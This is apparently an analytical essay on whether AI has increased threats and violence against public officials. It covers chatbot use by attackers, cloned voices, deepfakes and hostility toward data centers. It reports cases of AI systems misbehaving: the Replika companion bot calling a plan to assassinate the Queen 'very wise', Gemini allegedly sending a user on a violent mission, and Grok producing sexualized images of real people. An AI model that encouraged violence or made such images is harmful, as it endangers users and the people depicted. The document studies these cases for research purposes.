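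Even in the best-documented cases, a chat log isn't enough to judge whether the attacker needed AI. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck, which exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about buying a phone anonymously. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that the local sheriff called his use of ChatGPT a "game changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only already public information, along with warnings.

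If OpenAI is right, a search engine would have served Livelsberger nearly as well, and he was already an experienced soldier. The case shows that he used AI, but he probably didn't need it. The experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern. The explosion may not have been political violence, since the FBI thought it was probably a suicide and officials said that Livelsberger had no animosity toward Donald Trump.

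The bomber in Palm Springs, California, appears to have had a human accomplice. Guy Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic on May 17, 2025, killing himself and injuring others. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application that show Bartkus researching explosions that January. Three days after that research, Daniel Park, who shared his belief that people should not be born without their consent, came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park had already shipped him explosive ingredients and that the two men ran experiments together in a garage.

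Prosecutors said Park's purchases and shipments began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to SAN's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*. If the date is correct, the preparations began before either man could have consulted ChatGPT, and the chatbot at most helped a plot that already had materials and a second participant. Park died in custody weeks after prosecutors charged him, so no trial will test these allegations.

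Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* notes that a manifesto attributed to him claimed he had used ChatGPT in his planning. Police later corroborated his use of AI, finding that he had made hundreds of searches with it, some about how to stab someone, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, a news report carried by a Maryland intelligence center.

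A knife attack needs no technical advice, so the chatbot is unlikely to have made this one possible. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot made the attack more likely. The boy's hundreds of queries may have deepened his fixation or only reflected it. The court convicted him of three attempted murders, but a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, which makes it even harder to say what different answers would have changed.

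None of the three attackers went after a public official. For officials, these cases are evidence only about how attackers in general use AI.

Chatbots can sometimes give an attacker more help than a web search would. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, and judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. But whether an attacker needed that help depends on whether a lack of information was stopping them, which the test doesn't measure. It does not seem to have been stopping Bartkus, and it plainly wasn't stopping the boy in Pirkkala.

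### Why a list of AI cases can't show an increase

A list of attackers who used AI leaves out attackers who didn't use it and the far larger number of people who use AI and attack nobody. The list will therefore grow as AI becomes more popular, even if AI doesn't make attacks more likely.

Suppose 300 people carry out attacks every year. In the first year, 10 percent of them consult a chatbot beforehand, and in the second year 30 percent do, because everyone is using chatbots more. A complete list of attackers who used AI would grow from 30 to 90, even though the total number of attackers stayed the same. A list of terrorists who used online maps would have grown in the same way in the 2000s.

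Dividing the number of attackers who used AI by the total number of attacks would help, but analysts would have to choose which attacks to count. In ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), seven incidents driven by personal grievances make up 9 percent of the total, which implies about 78 incidents. START counted 332 terrorism events in the US that year. If ten attackers had used AI, that would be 13 percent of the first total and 3 percent of the second. Neither percentage would be reliable unless somebody had checked the other cases for AI use.

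Even an accurate figure for the share of attackers who used AI would show only how common that use was among them. To show that chatbot users were more likely to attack, researchers would have to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack. If 30 percent of attackers had used a chatbot to plan something that year, and 30 percent of other men their age had too, there would be no association between chatbot use and attacks.

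The totals don't show a surge either. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) records 2,944 terrorist attacks worldwide in 2025, nearly 22 percent fewer than in 2024, and 5,582 deaths, a fall of 28 percent. Broekaert and Webber saw AI-assisted plots rise that same year. The fall is weak evidence that AI is harmless, because the known cases are too few to noticeably affect a global total. Even if all the roughly 30 cases on Tech Against Terrorism's tracker had happened in 2025, they would have been about 1 percent of that year's attacks.

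The US House of Representatives passed a bill in November 2025 that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist organizations use generative AI. Yearly assessments by one agency could be more consistent than lists compiled from the news. But the bill concerns organizations, while the American cases so far mostly involve one or two people.

### The Boko Haram interviews

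Lists of public cases also miss whatever police and reporters never see. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, looked for AI use inside Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of its two main factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

They described far more use than outsiders had suspected. Both factions had dedicated units that put questions to commercial chatbots and passed the answers to commanders before, during and after operations. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Juelich says militants treated AI as a general-purpose technology for whatever questions came up.

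The interviewees believed that AI had helped, crediting it with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich does not measure how large these gains were or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

Former members may misremember or exaggerate how sophisticated their group was. They also all describe the same two organizations, so agreement among the 27 is weaker evidence than agreement among people from 27 separate groups would be. However, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich had worked on the movement for almost a decade, and a specialist at Leiden University thought the accounts fitted his own research. The interviewees described AI training that ran from 2023 to 2025, according to HSToday, so their accounts concern models weaker than today's.

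A bigger difficulty is that the factions may have received other help along with AI. Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders in using it. Juelich suggests that AI skills spread by the same routes as knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. If so, the trainers could have improved the factions' attacks in other ways on the same visits. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, based on an interview with Juelich, also mentions the internet and the expertise of foreign and local fighters.

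Attack counts can't separate these influences. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that attacks by Islamic State West Africa Province, the faction aligned with Islamic State, rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. The former members dated the first AI training to 2023, so if AI drove the increase, it took more than a year to show. In a war, drones, army deployments or a change in strategy could each produce an increase that large.

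Many terrorism researchers had expected much less use of AI. Ten months before the Cambridge study, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) set out to explain why terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* says terrorist groups are often cautious because a failed experiment can be fatal, and it expects AI's effects to accumulate gradually. Broekaert and Clarke warn against assuming that a new technology transforms terrorism merely because it makes new tactics possible. Other skeptics add that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable tools such as knives and vehicles, and that researching a target faster makes them more efficient without giving them a new ability.

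The interviews are good evidence against the claim that adoption is slow, at least in these two factions. They do little to weaken the skeptics' other argument, because the fighters described improvements to things they already did, and Boko Haram was bombing and raiding long before its fighters had chatbots.

An efficiency gain can still increase the number of attacks if it eases whatever limits the group. If planning an operation takes three weeks instead of four, a group limited only by its planners could carry out a third more operations a year, but a group short of fighters, fuel or explosives would carry out no more than before. The evidence shows that Boko Haram used AI extensively and makes it plausible that some of its attacks would have been less effective without AI, but it does not establish that AI increased the number of attacks.

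### Machine-written threats and false emergency calls

The ability to produce many messages easily helps harassers more than attackers. A bomber still needs materials and a way to reach the target, while someone who wants to frighten a county clerk needs only words and an email address. If AI has increased anything so far, it is more likely to have increased threats than bombings.

Yet there is no public count of threats to officials written by chatbots. The text rarely shows whether a chatbot wrote it, and prosecutors have little reason to find out, because a threat charge depends on what the message said, who sent it and what the sender had in mind. Surveys can't supply the count either, because although an official can say whether she received a video with her own face in it, she can't say whether software wrote an email.

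There are documented cases of people using AI to write threats to officials, but no data on how often this happens. The closest evidence on how AI affects public messages is still the Change.org study, in which a writing tool made petitions longer but did not bring in more people. The effect on threats could be different because a threat, unlike a petition that needs signatures, can work even if only one person reads it.

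Harassers could also make large numbers of threats before chatbots. Swatting means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home or workplace. Alan Filion, a California teenager, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and January 2024. Some of the calls targeted government officials. A federal court sentenced him to four years in prison in February 2025.

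Vice reported in 2023 that an online swatting service used a computer-generated voice, and investigators later tied the service to Filion. Such a voice disguises the caller and never sounds nervous. But simple text-to-speech programs had been available for decades, so even this well-documented use of synthetic speech is poor evidence that recent AI was necessary.

AI-generated pictures can also cause false emergency calls by fooling the caller. In the autumn of 2025, teenagers pranked their parents by sending them AI-generated pictures of a homeless man inside the family home. Some parents called the police, who responded as they would to a real break-in. Police departments in Massachusetts and Texas asked people to stop. Those calls would almost certainly not have happened without the pictures. The targets were families, but someone could use the same trick against a mayor.

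No one knows how often that happens. The FBI has collected swatting reports from police departments since 2023, but no published national series separates calls with synthetic voices or images from the rest.

### Cloned voices

People have mostly used cloned voices to deceive those who trust an official. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April somebody had been impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. That summer the State Department told its diplomats that an impostor using AI had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

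This is impersonation to gain information or access, and it does not fit the definition of harassment unless the impostor also means to hurt the official. An analyst who counted these messages together with threats would find a rise in "AI-enabled incidents against officials" that did not reflect more hostility.

Such fakes can be cheap and quick to make. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it cost him a dollar and took less than 20 minutes. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned it, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025. A database built from convictions would therefore omit this well-known case.

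A fake voice recording can also lead other people to harass the person it imitates. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Strangers sent him threats, and police provided security at his home. Investigators concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with AI after Eiswert began looking into Darien's conduct. Darien took a plea deal in April 2025, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail.

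The Pikesville case is better evidence that AI was necessary than any of the explosions. The people who threatened Eiswert had no quarrel with him before they heard the clip, and they believed it because it sounded like him. Darien could have forged an email or started a rumor, but either would have been easier to doubt. The senders didn't need AI to make their threats, so detectives who examined only their phones might have found no trace of it.

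This case shows that researchers counting threats should link each wave to whatever set it off and record whether that was a fake, though we can't tell from one case how common the pattern is.

### Sexual fakes of women in politics

The evidence for an increase is strongest for sexual fakes, though it is better for women in general than for officials. In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, searched known deepfake sites for members of Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual fakes of 26 members. Of these members, 25 were women, about one in six of the women then in Congress.

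One fake can be posted and discussed many times, so the number of mentions is not the number of images or perpetrators. The search was also a single snapshot with no earlier count for comparison, so it measures how widespread the abuse was but not whether it was growing.

Sexual fakes of politicians were circulating before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In April 2022, a fake sexual video of Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, spread on WhatsApp a few weeks before an election in which she was defending her seat. People had widely used face-swapping software, which is a form of AI, to make such fakes since 2017. A study that dates the arrival of AI to November 2022 would therefore count this earlier abuse as part of a world without AI. For sexual fakes, the comparison should instead be with a world in which people have only ordinary photo editing.

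The scale grew at the end of December 2025, when users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs and the chatbot posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The people depicted included Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch.

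The Center's broad definition included people in swimwear, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. Even so, the tool increased the number of sexual fakes rather than just replacing other ways of making them. If nine-tenths of the images were harmless, the remaining 300,000 would still be far more than people could have made by hand in 11 days. The surge also began when users discovered what the tool would do, and the evidence on attacks shows no similar timing.

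The same episode shows that people used AI to make images of officials, and very plausibly that the images would not have been made without it, but it doesn't establish a rate. Nobody has published how many of the three million images showed officeholders, or how many such images appeared in an ordinary 11-day period beforehand. Harris and Busch are famous enough for researchers to recognize, but researchers would probably have missed a school board member in the sample.

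Surveys do not yet show whether AI has increased the harassment of officials. In a survey UN Women published in December 2025, about a quarter of the women reported experiencing online violence involving AI. The respondents were human rights defenders, activists, journalists and other public communicators, not a random sample of officials. The survey had only one round, so it does not show a trend.

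Prosecutions should eventually provide another data series. The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Charges under the act will rise from zero whether or not the abuse increases, because there was no such federal offence before. They will probably keep growing for several years as prosecutors learn to use the law.

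### Chatbots that encouraged someone

Police caught Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise". Hall (2025) draws attention to the case in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his report as the United Kingdom's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. Because Chail pleaded guilty under the Treason Act, a database of terrorism convictions would not include him.

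Sarai's encouragement is documented, but its effect on Chail is less certain. The court heard that he had previously applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. But he was also lonely and suicidal, and a friend who called the plan insane might have stopped him. Sarai's approval probably made it easier for him to go ahead. Without it, he plausibly would not have made the attempt when he did, but there is weaker evidence that he would not have made it at all.

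More recent cases have led some researchers to treat chatbots as more than a source of information. A GNET analysis argues that a chatbot can shape a person's grievance, fixation and intent even when no extremist is directing the conversation. Its examples include the cases in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Palm Springs, and the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had considered reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations to the police.

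Investigators would find a long and violent chat log whether or not the chatbot influenced the attacker. Professional threat assessors have long looked for "leakage", signs of an intended attack that a person lets slip, and most people in the Secret Service study had let such signs slip. Some of today's attackers will write to a chatbot what they would once have put in a diary, and the log then shows leakage but no influence.

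The order of events can help show whether a chatbot influenced someone or only recorded their plans. If the person described a finished plan in the first conversation, they were probably using the chatbot as a diary. Influence is more likely if the target or method first appeared in the chatbot's replies, or if the person had doubts and the chatbot argued against them. Investigators need the whole log, including the replies, to establish this order, but news reports usually quote only a few of the user's questions.

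A Florida case would fit the second pattern if its allegations are true. Ingram's *The handler was the app* discusses it alongside the Boko Haram study and presents it as the harder problem. On September 29, 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, 36, drove an hour and a half from his home to a storage facility near Miami's airport. His father's lawsuit against Google alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, had sent him there, armed with knives, to intercept a truck and stage a catastrophic accident. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself a few days later. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

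If the lawsuit's account is right, the mission was invented in the conversation, so Gavalas probably would not have made the same trip without a chatbot. The trip would not appear in any count of attacks, because nobody was attacked.

No one has published a count of threat-assessment cases in which a chatbot encouraged someone. Such a count would not show the net effect on violence, because threat-assessment teams see people who have already alarmed somebody, not users whom a chatbot talked out of violence. Such users plausibly exist, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 percent on average. The effect lasted at least two months. If chatbots can weaken a belief that feeds hostility, they can presumably strengthen one too, so they could increase or reduce violence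 overall.

### Synthetic content in riots

On July 29, 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. Within hours, posts on social media gave him a false, Muslim-sounding name and described him as an asylum seeker, though he was born in Cardiff. Riots began in Southport the next evening and spread to other towns over the following week. Rioters attacked mosques, police officers and hotels housing asylum seekers.

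AI-generated images circulated widely at the time. One showed bearded men with knives chasing a crying child in a Union Jack shirt outside Parliament. An anonymous account posted it on X, and the post received about 900,000 views. Other people used AI to make anti-immigrant songs and posters for protests.

However, the most damaging claim was a made-up name for the suspect, which anyone could have typed without AI. It was effective because the police had released little about the suspect, who was under 18, and people wanted to know who he was. The image of the men with knives gave people who were already angry something to share. It was not presented as a record of a real event, and a cartoon or an old photograph could have served the same purpose. In a 2025 review, the police inspectorate pointed to deprivation and loss of trust in the police, as well as false claims online.

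England had larger riots in August 2011, after police shot a man in London, and young people spread the word by BlackBerry messages. Rioting on this scale therefore does not require generative AI. People certainly used it in 2024, and some of the individual posts may have depended on it, but the riots probably would have happened without it.

A study like the one on the PEGIDA marches could test whether, among towns equally hostile to immigration, riots later that week were more likely where residents had seen more of the synthetic images in the first days. Researchers would need X's records of who saw which posts. They would also have to separate the effect of the images from that of the false name, since many of the same people saw both.

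## Is opposition to AI itself producing threats and violence?

Anger at AI, or at the data centers that house its computers, was the apparent motive for a shooting and a firebombing in the United States in April 2026. Officials in several states have also reported death threats over data centers. In these cases AI is the grievance, so they could have happened even if nobody involved had ever used a chatbot. There have been few attacks, and much of the evidence about motive consists of allegations. It is also unclear whether opposition to AI adds to the total amount of violence or only gives hostile people a new target.

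### The incidents of 2026

The clearest attack on an official is the April 6 shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. Gibson had voted for a data center the week before, and some of the 13 shots landed near where he had played with his child hours earlier, according to Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* Opposition to data centers was already widespread in the county but had not previously turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

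Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the case that week, so the main public evidence of motive is the note reading "No Data Centers". The note doesn't show whether the shooter objected to AI or to the data center itself.

Four days later, prosecutors say, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports further allegations that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Altman is not a public official, so the attack belongs in a count of political violence but not of attacks on officials.

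Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on May 5 to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026). The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) adds two federal charges, one for possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that includes firebombs, and one under the law against destroying property with fire or explosives. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

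Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, though that call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

In May, Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, announced that she was resigning because of death threats. The township board had voted against rezoning farmland for a large data center, but the developer sued, and the board settled and let the project go ahead, according to Gizmodo's *Local tech battles are pushing leaders to tears and fits of mania*. Zink said people had told her they would tar and feather her. Others harassed board members without threatening them, by wishing that they would die of Lyme disease, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats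 and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprinted Newsweek report.

The most serious alleged plot has the weakest link to AI. On July 9 a federal grand jury indicted eight men over a plan to attack a cage-fighting show at the White House on June 14 with drones and snipers. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026), they intended to kill the president, the vice president, Israel's prime minister and Elon Musk, among others. AP's *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (2026) reports that court records leave it unclear how close they came to being able to carry out the attack. Two pleaded not guilty, and the court set a trial for September 14, according to News Radio 540's *White House UFC Attack Plot Suspects Enter Plea* (2026).

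The link to data centers in this case comes from a 19-year-old suspect's mother, who called the police four days before the event. Prosecutors say she described an online group that complained about government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centers using up communities' water. The Washington Times (2026) also lists the alliance with Israel and the influence of wealthy elites among the grievances. The Justice Department's announcement of the indictment doesn't mention data centers.

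Local officials reported more threats in August. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* describes a county commissioner in Utah with police stationed outside his house, and online posts calling for violence against the whole government of Salix, Iowa, a town of 300. In Marshall, Michigan, police warned council members of a credible death threat nine days after the council passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Nobody knew whether the sender supported or opposed data centers. NBC News found that officials were receiving death threats whichever way they voted.

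A threat about a data center does not always come from an opponent of AI. A researcher who classified threats only by subject would put an angry construction contractor and an angry neighbor in the same category.

| Incident | Type | Evidence that AI or data centers were the grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson's home | Violence against an official | A note about data centers |
| Altman's home | Violence against a company head | Writings attributed to the accused, whose lawyer points to psychosis |
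| Saline Township | Threats and harassment | The treasurer's account, tied to one project |
| White House plot | Foiled plot | One of several complaints, reported by a suspect's mother |
| Marshall council | Threat | Tied to one project, but the sender's position is unknown |

Some attacks on officials only appear to fit this pattern. In August dozens of bullets hit the home of an official in Georgia, where disputes over data centers had been in the national news. Atlanta police said the shooting was not politically motivated, according to 95.5 WSB's *Two arrested after dozens of bullets strike Georgia official’s home* (2026). If police had made no arrests, someone compiling a list could easily have included it with the Gibson shooting.

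### A year of posts about data centers

Researchers can learn little from such rare incidents about how widespread the anger is, so they have turned to social media. Analysts at The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies terrorism and extremism, collected posts from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit, for *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). They searched by hand and with software, using a Boolean query (keywords joined with "and", "or" and "not"). The query covered data centers, not AI in general.

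Most of the opposition concerned electricity or water. The number of posts was high all year, surged in April 2026 and then stayed higher. Individual news stories drove the peaks. One came in late May, after Georgia residents blamed the construction of a Meta data center for their dirty water and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing.

The Soufan Center reported hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. These came in short bursts that died away. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, and only a small minority targeted council members, planning commissions or companies. Tom's Hardware summarized the monitoring as showing that threats had stayed elevated since April, but the lasting rise the Soufan Center reported was in general discussion of data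 centers, not in threats.

A collection of posts like this can show what people are angry about, which events provoke them and what kinds of target they mention, but not how many people are dangerous. One person can write dozens of posts, and the analysts judged much of the violent language to be rhetorical, such as animated pictures of guillotines under an announcement of a new data center. Keyword searches can also pick up nonviolent political speech, since "kill the data center" may only mean voting it down. Threats disguised with emojis or deliberate misspellings are harder to find.

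The monitoring is also weak evidence of a trend in threats, because the Soufan Center's brief gives neither the wording of the query nor monthly counts. Suppose 100,000 posts a month oppose data centers and one in 1,000 contains a threat. If the number of posts triples and the share stays the same, threats rise from 100 to 300 a month, even though the average opponent is no more violent. The brief also lacks a comparison with unrelated posts, which ISD used to account for general growth on the platforms.

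The search of X and Reddit mostly missed Facebook and public meetings, where much of the argument over local projects takes place. Heatmap found that in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers", the top comment on the Gibson shooting began "Good. They should be afraid" and had almost 640 likes. Approving of a shooting isn't a threat, but it does suggest that some people would tolerate another one.

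Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, told Heatmap that she did not expect a huge increase in violence against people but worried about more sabotage. Her view fits the mix of threats in the data, although attackers seldom threaten their targets first.

### The accountability gap

In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, offered a theory of why anger at AI might lead to violence. He argues that AI can create the conditions in which violence starts, whether or not any attacker uses it. Until then, most researchers had studied how terrorists use AI.

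His theory sorts the grievances into three domains. The first is economic, and includes lost jobs, the concentration of wealth, and the local water and electricity that data centers use. The second concerns the power of governments and other institutions. People may believe that regulators serve the industry, object to AI in surveillance and war, or fear that nobody will stop AI from causing human extinction. The third is personal and social, and includes isolation, the loss of a professional identity, and the suicide of a relative who had confided in a chatbot.

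In all three, it is often unclear who is responsible for the harm. A company may replace a worker with software although no manager singled that worker out. A benefits office may reject a claim because of a program whose designers had never heard of the claimant. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) calls this an "accountability gap". Discontent more easily becomes violence when there is somebody to blame, so the theory predicts that people will direct their anger at whoever or whatever visibly represents AI, including executives, local officials and buildings. AI's rapid spread makes this worse, because courts, regulators and welfare systems take years to respond, and people may conclude that lawful complaint is useless.

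Veilleux-Lepage himself raises the main objection to his theory, which is that it seems to predict far more violence than there is. Hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties he describes, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He replies that grievance is necessary but not sufficient, and that the usual processes of radicalization affect only a very small number of the people who feel it.

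The reply removes the contradiction but makes the theory hard to test. If nearly everyone has some grievance about AI, then nearly every attacker will too, including those who would have acted without it. The theory also doesn't predict when violence will happen or how much there will be. To be useful for measurement, it would have to predict where violence is more likely, for example in places where people have lost jobs to automation and have no means of appeal.

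The Gibson case is also an imperfect fit for the accountability gap, because residents knew exactly who had voted for the data center, as they would with a landfill or a prison. If the gap matters, officials who approve data centers should receive more threats than officials who approve equally unpopular projects unrelated to AI. If they don't, ordinary anger at a visible decision-maker is a sufficient explanation.

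Another part of the theory is that better security for executives pushes attackers toward people with less protection, such as local officials, who usually have no guards and whose addresses are often public. Veilleux-Lepage told Newsweek that the violence "displaces toward softer, more accessible targets", according to the Miami Herald. This is plausible, but the two April attacks aren't evidence of it, because the shooting at Gibson's house came before the firebombing of Altman's, and nothing public suggests that Gibson's attacker had first considered an executive. Testing for displacement would require records of attacks on both groups before and after companies increased their security.

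### Added or redirected?

An attack over AI raises the total number of attacks only if the attacker would otherwise have attacked nobody. If he would have attacked another target over another cause, AI has redirected the violence, which matters to the new target but doesn't change the total.

In the alleged White House plot, opposition to AI seems mostly to have changed the target of violence that would have been planned anyway, and it may not have done even that. The plot's members are accused of planning to kill national leaders and had several other complaints, so they would plausibly have made the same plan without any data centers.

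The evidence is mixed on whether Moreno-Gama would have become violent without AI. The Soufan Center reports that his online writing moved from an interest in AI safety to a fear that AI threatened humanity's existence, and finally to an endorsement of martyrdom. Such a gradual, specific development suggests that he would not have attacked anyone without AI. But if he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he might have fixated on something else. Nobody can answer the same question about Gibson's attacker until police identify somebody.

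The total number of threats can help show whether opposition to AI adds threats or redirects them from other subjects, which individual cases can't show. Suppose a county's officials receive 20 threats a year, mostly about schools and elections. A company then proposes a data center, and the next year they receive 12 threats about it and 14 about everything else. If nothing else changed, the data center added six threats and redirected six. Counting only threats that mention data centers would make the increase look like 12. Researchers therefore need the number of threats on every subject, in counties with and without a proposed data center.

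People who send threats over a data center may live far from it. The Week's *The data center backlash* cites a June survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners in which only 8 percent of data-center opponents lived near one, and 63 percent had a negative view of AI. The article takes this as a sign that data centers stand in for AI and big technology companies. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because few Americans live near a data center, and half of all adults in a Pew survey were more concerned than excited about AI. The survey of opponents still suggests that comparing neighboring counties would miss some of the effect.

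Attacks on phone masts in 2020 are a useful precedent for violence that adds to the total instead of replacing other attacks. During the first months of the pandemic, a false theory spread online that 5G signals caused or worsened Covid-19, and people attacked about 90 masts in Britain. Most of these attacks were probably additional, because arson against masts had been rare before and no other kind of arson fell by a similar amount, as it might have if the same people had changed targets.

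The wave faded within months, although companies kept building 5G masts. It seems to have depended on the combination of a new technology, a frightening event and a rumor. Anger at data centers may last longer because it is partly about real problems, such as noise and higher electricity bills. Data centers are also harder to sabotage because they usually have fences and staff, while masts often stand unguarded by a road.

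Wind farms are a better comparison for threats against officials and contractors. In the northern Netherlands, companies working on wind farms received threatening letters, and somebody dumped asbestos at building sites. In Montcalm County, Michigan, voters recalled several township officials in 2022 after a dispute over wind turbines, much as residents of Saline Township tried to recall theirs over the data center. These disputes were not about AI, so large construction projects that outsiders bring to rural places can evidently provoke this hostility by themselves.

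If data centers provoke threats at the same rate as wind farms, the AI industry is still responsible for the extra threats because it is building so much. But the cause would be construction rather than fear of AI, and building as many warehouses would lead to the same threats.

### Counting threats per project

Raw counts can't distinguish more hostile opponents from a larger number of disputes. Opposition to data centers has spread quickly. Hundreds of local groups were active in 42 states by the end of 2025, according to a report by the research firm Data Center Watch that the Soufan Center cites, and more than 500 towns had restricted construction by August 2026. A better measure divides threats by the number of contested projects:

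threat rate = threats linked to projects / contested projects

Suppose officials receive 10 threats over 100 contested data centers in one year and 30 threats over 400 in the next. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 7.5 per 100 projects. A headline saying that threats had tripled would be true, even though the average dispute drew fewer threats than the year before.

The rate can't replace the count, because officials have still received 30 threats. But combined with a rate for similar projects, it helps separate the effect of AI from that of construction:

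excess threats = contested data centers × (rate for data centers − rate for similar projects)

If wind farms and warehouses draw four threats per 100 contested projects, we would expect 16 threats from 400 equally unpopular projects unrelated to AI. The excess in the second year is therefore 400 × (0.075 − 0.04), or 14 threats. An estimate of the effect of hostility to AI in particular should start with those 14. The effect of the whole AI industry includes all 30 threats, minus any that were redirected.

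The comparison works only if the projects are similar in size, effect on neighbors and press coverage. A 1.4-gigawatt data center, like the one in Saline Township, is a much bigger change than a typical warehouse. Researchers could match each data center with a wind farm, quarry or power line of similar size in the same state.

Researchers also need a definition of "contested" that doesn't depend on threats or news coverage. One option is to count any project that drew at least one written objection in the official record. Researchers who find disputes through news stories will miss quiet ones and overstate the rate of threats, because reporters are more likely to cover a dispute once somebody has made a threat.

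Some disputes last for years, so researchers could also count threats per public hearing. Thirty threats over 1,200 hearings would be a rate of 2.5 per 100 hearings. This rate can rise even when nobody has become more hostile. Some councils have responded to threats by closing public comment, and if they hold fewer open hearings while the number of threats stays the same, the rate goes up. Publishing both rates would let readers see such a change.

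Even with the best denominator, the rate of shootings is very uncertain. One shooting in 400 contested projects is a rate of 0.25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.006 percent to 1.4 percent. A second shooting would double the estimated rate, but chance alone could explain the increase.

### Lawful opposition is not extremism

Most opponents of data centers do nothing more than vote, protest or speak at meetings. Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll that the Soufan Center cites. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestricted construction, according to Fortune (2026). Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, but that group and many others distanced themselves from the attack and from violence in general.

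People with a stake in the outcome have sometimes blurred this distinction. After the Gibson shooting, a data-center trade group blamed opponents' "increasingly heated and false language". Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion data center in Utah, has claimed that national opposition groups receive Chinese funding.

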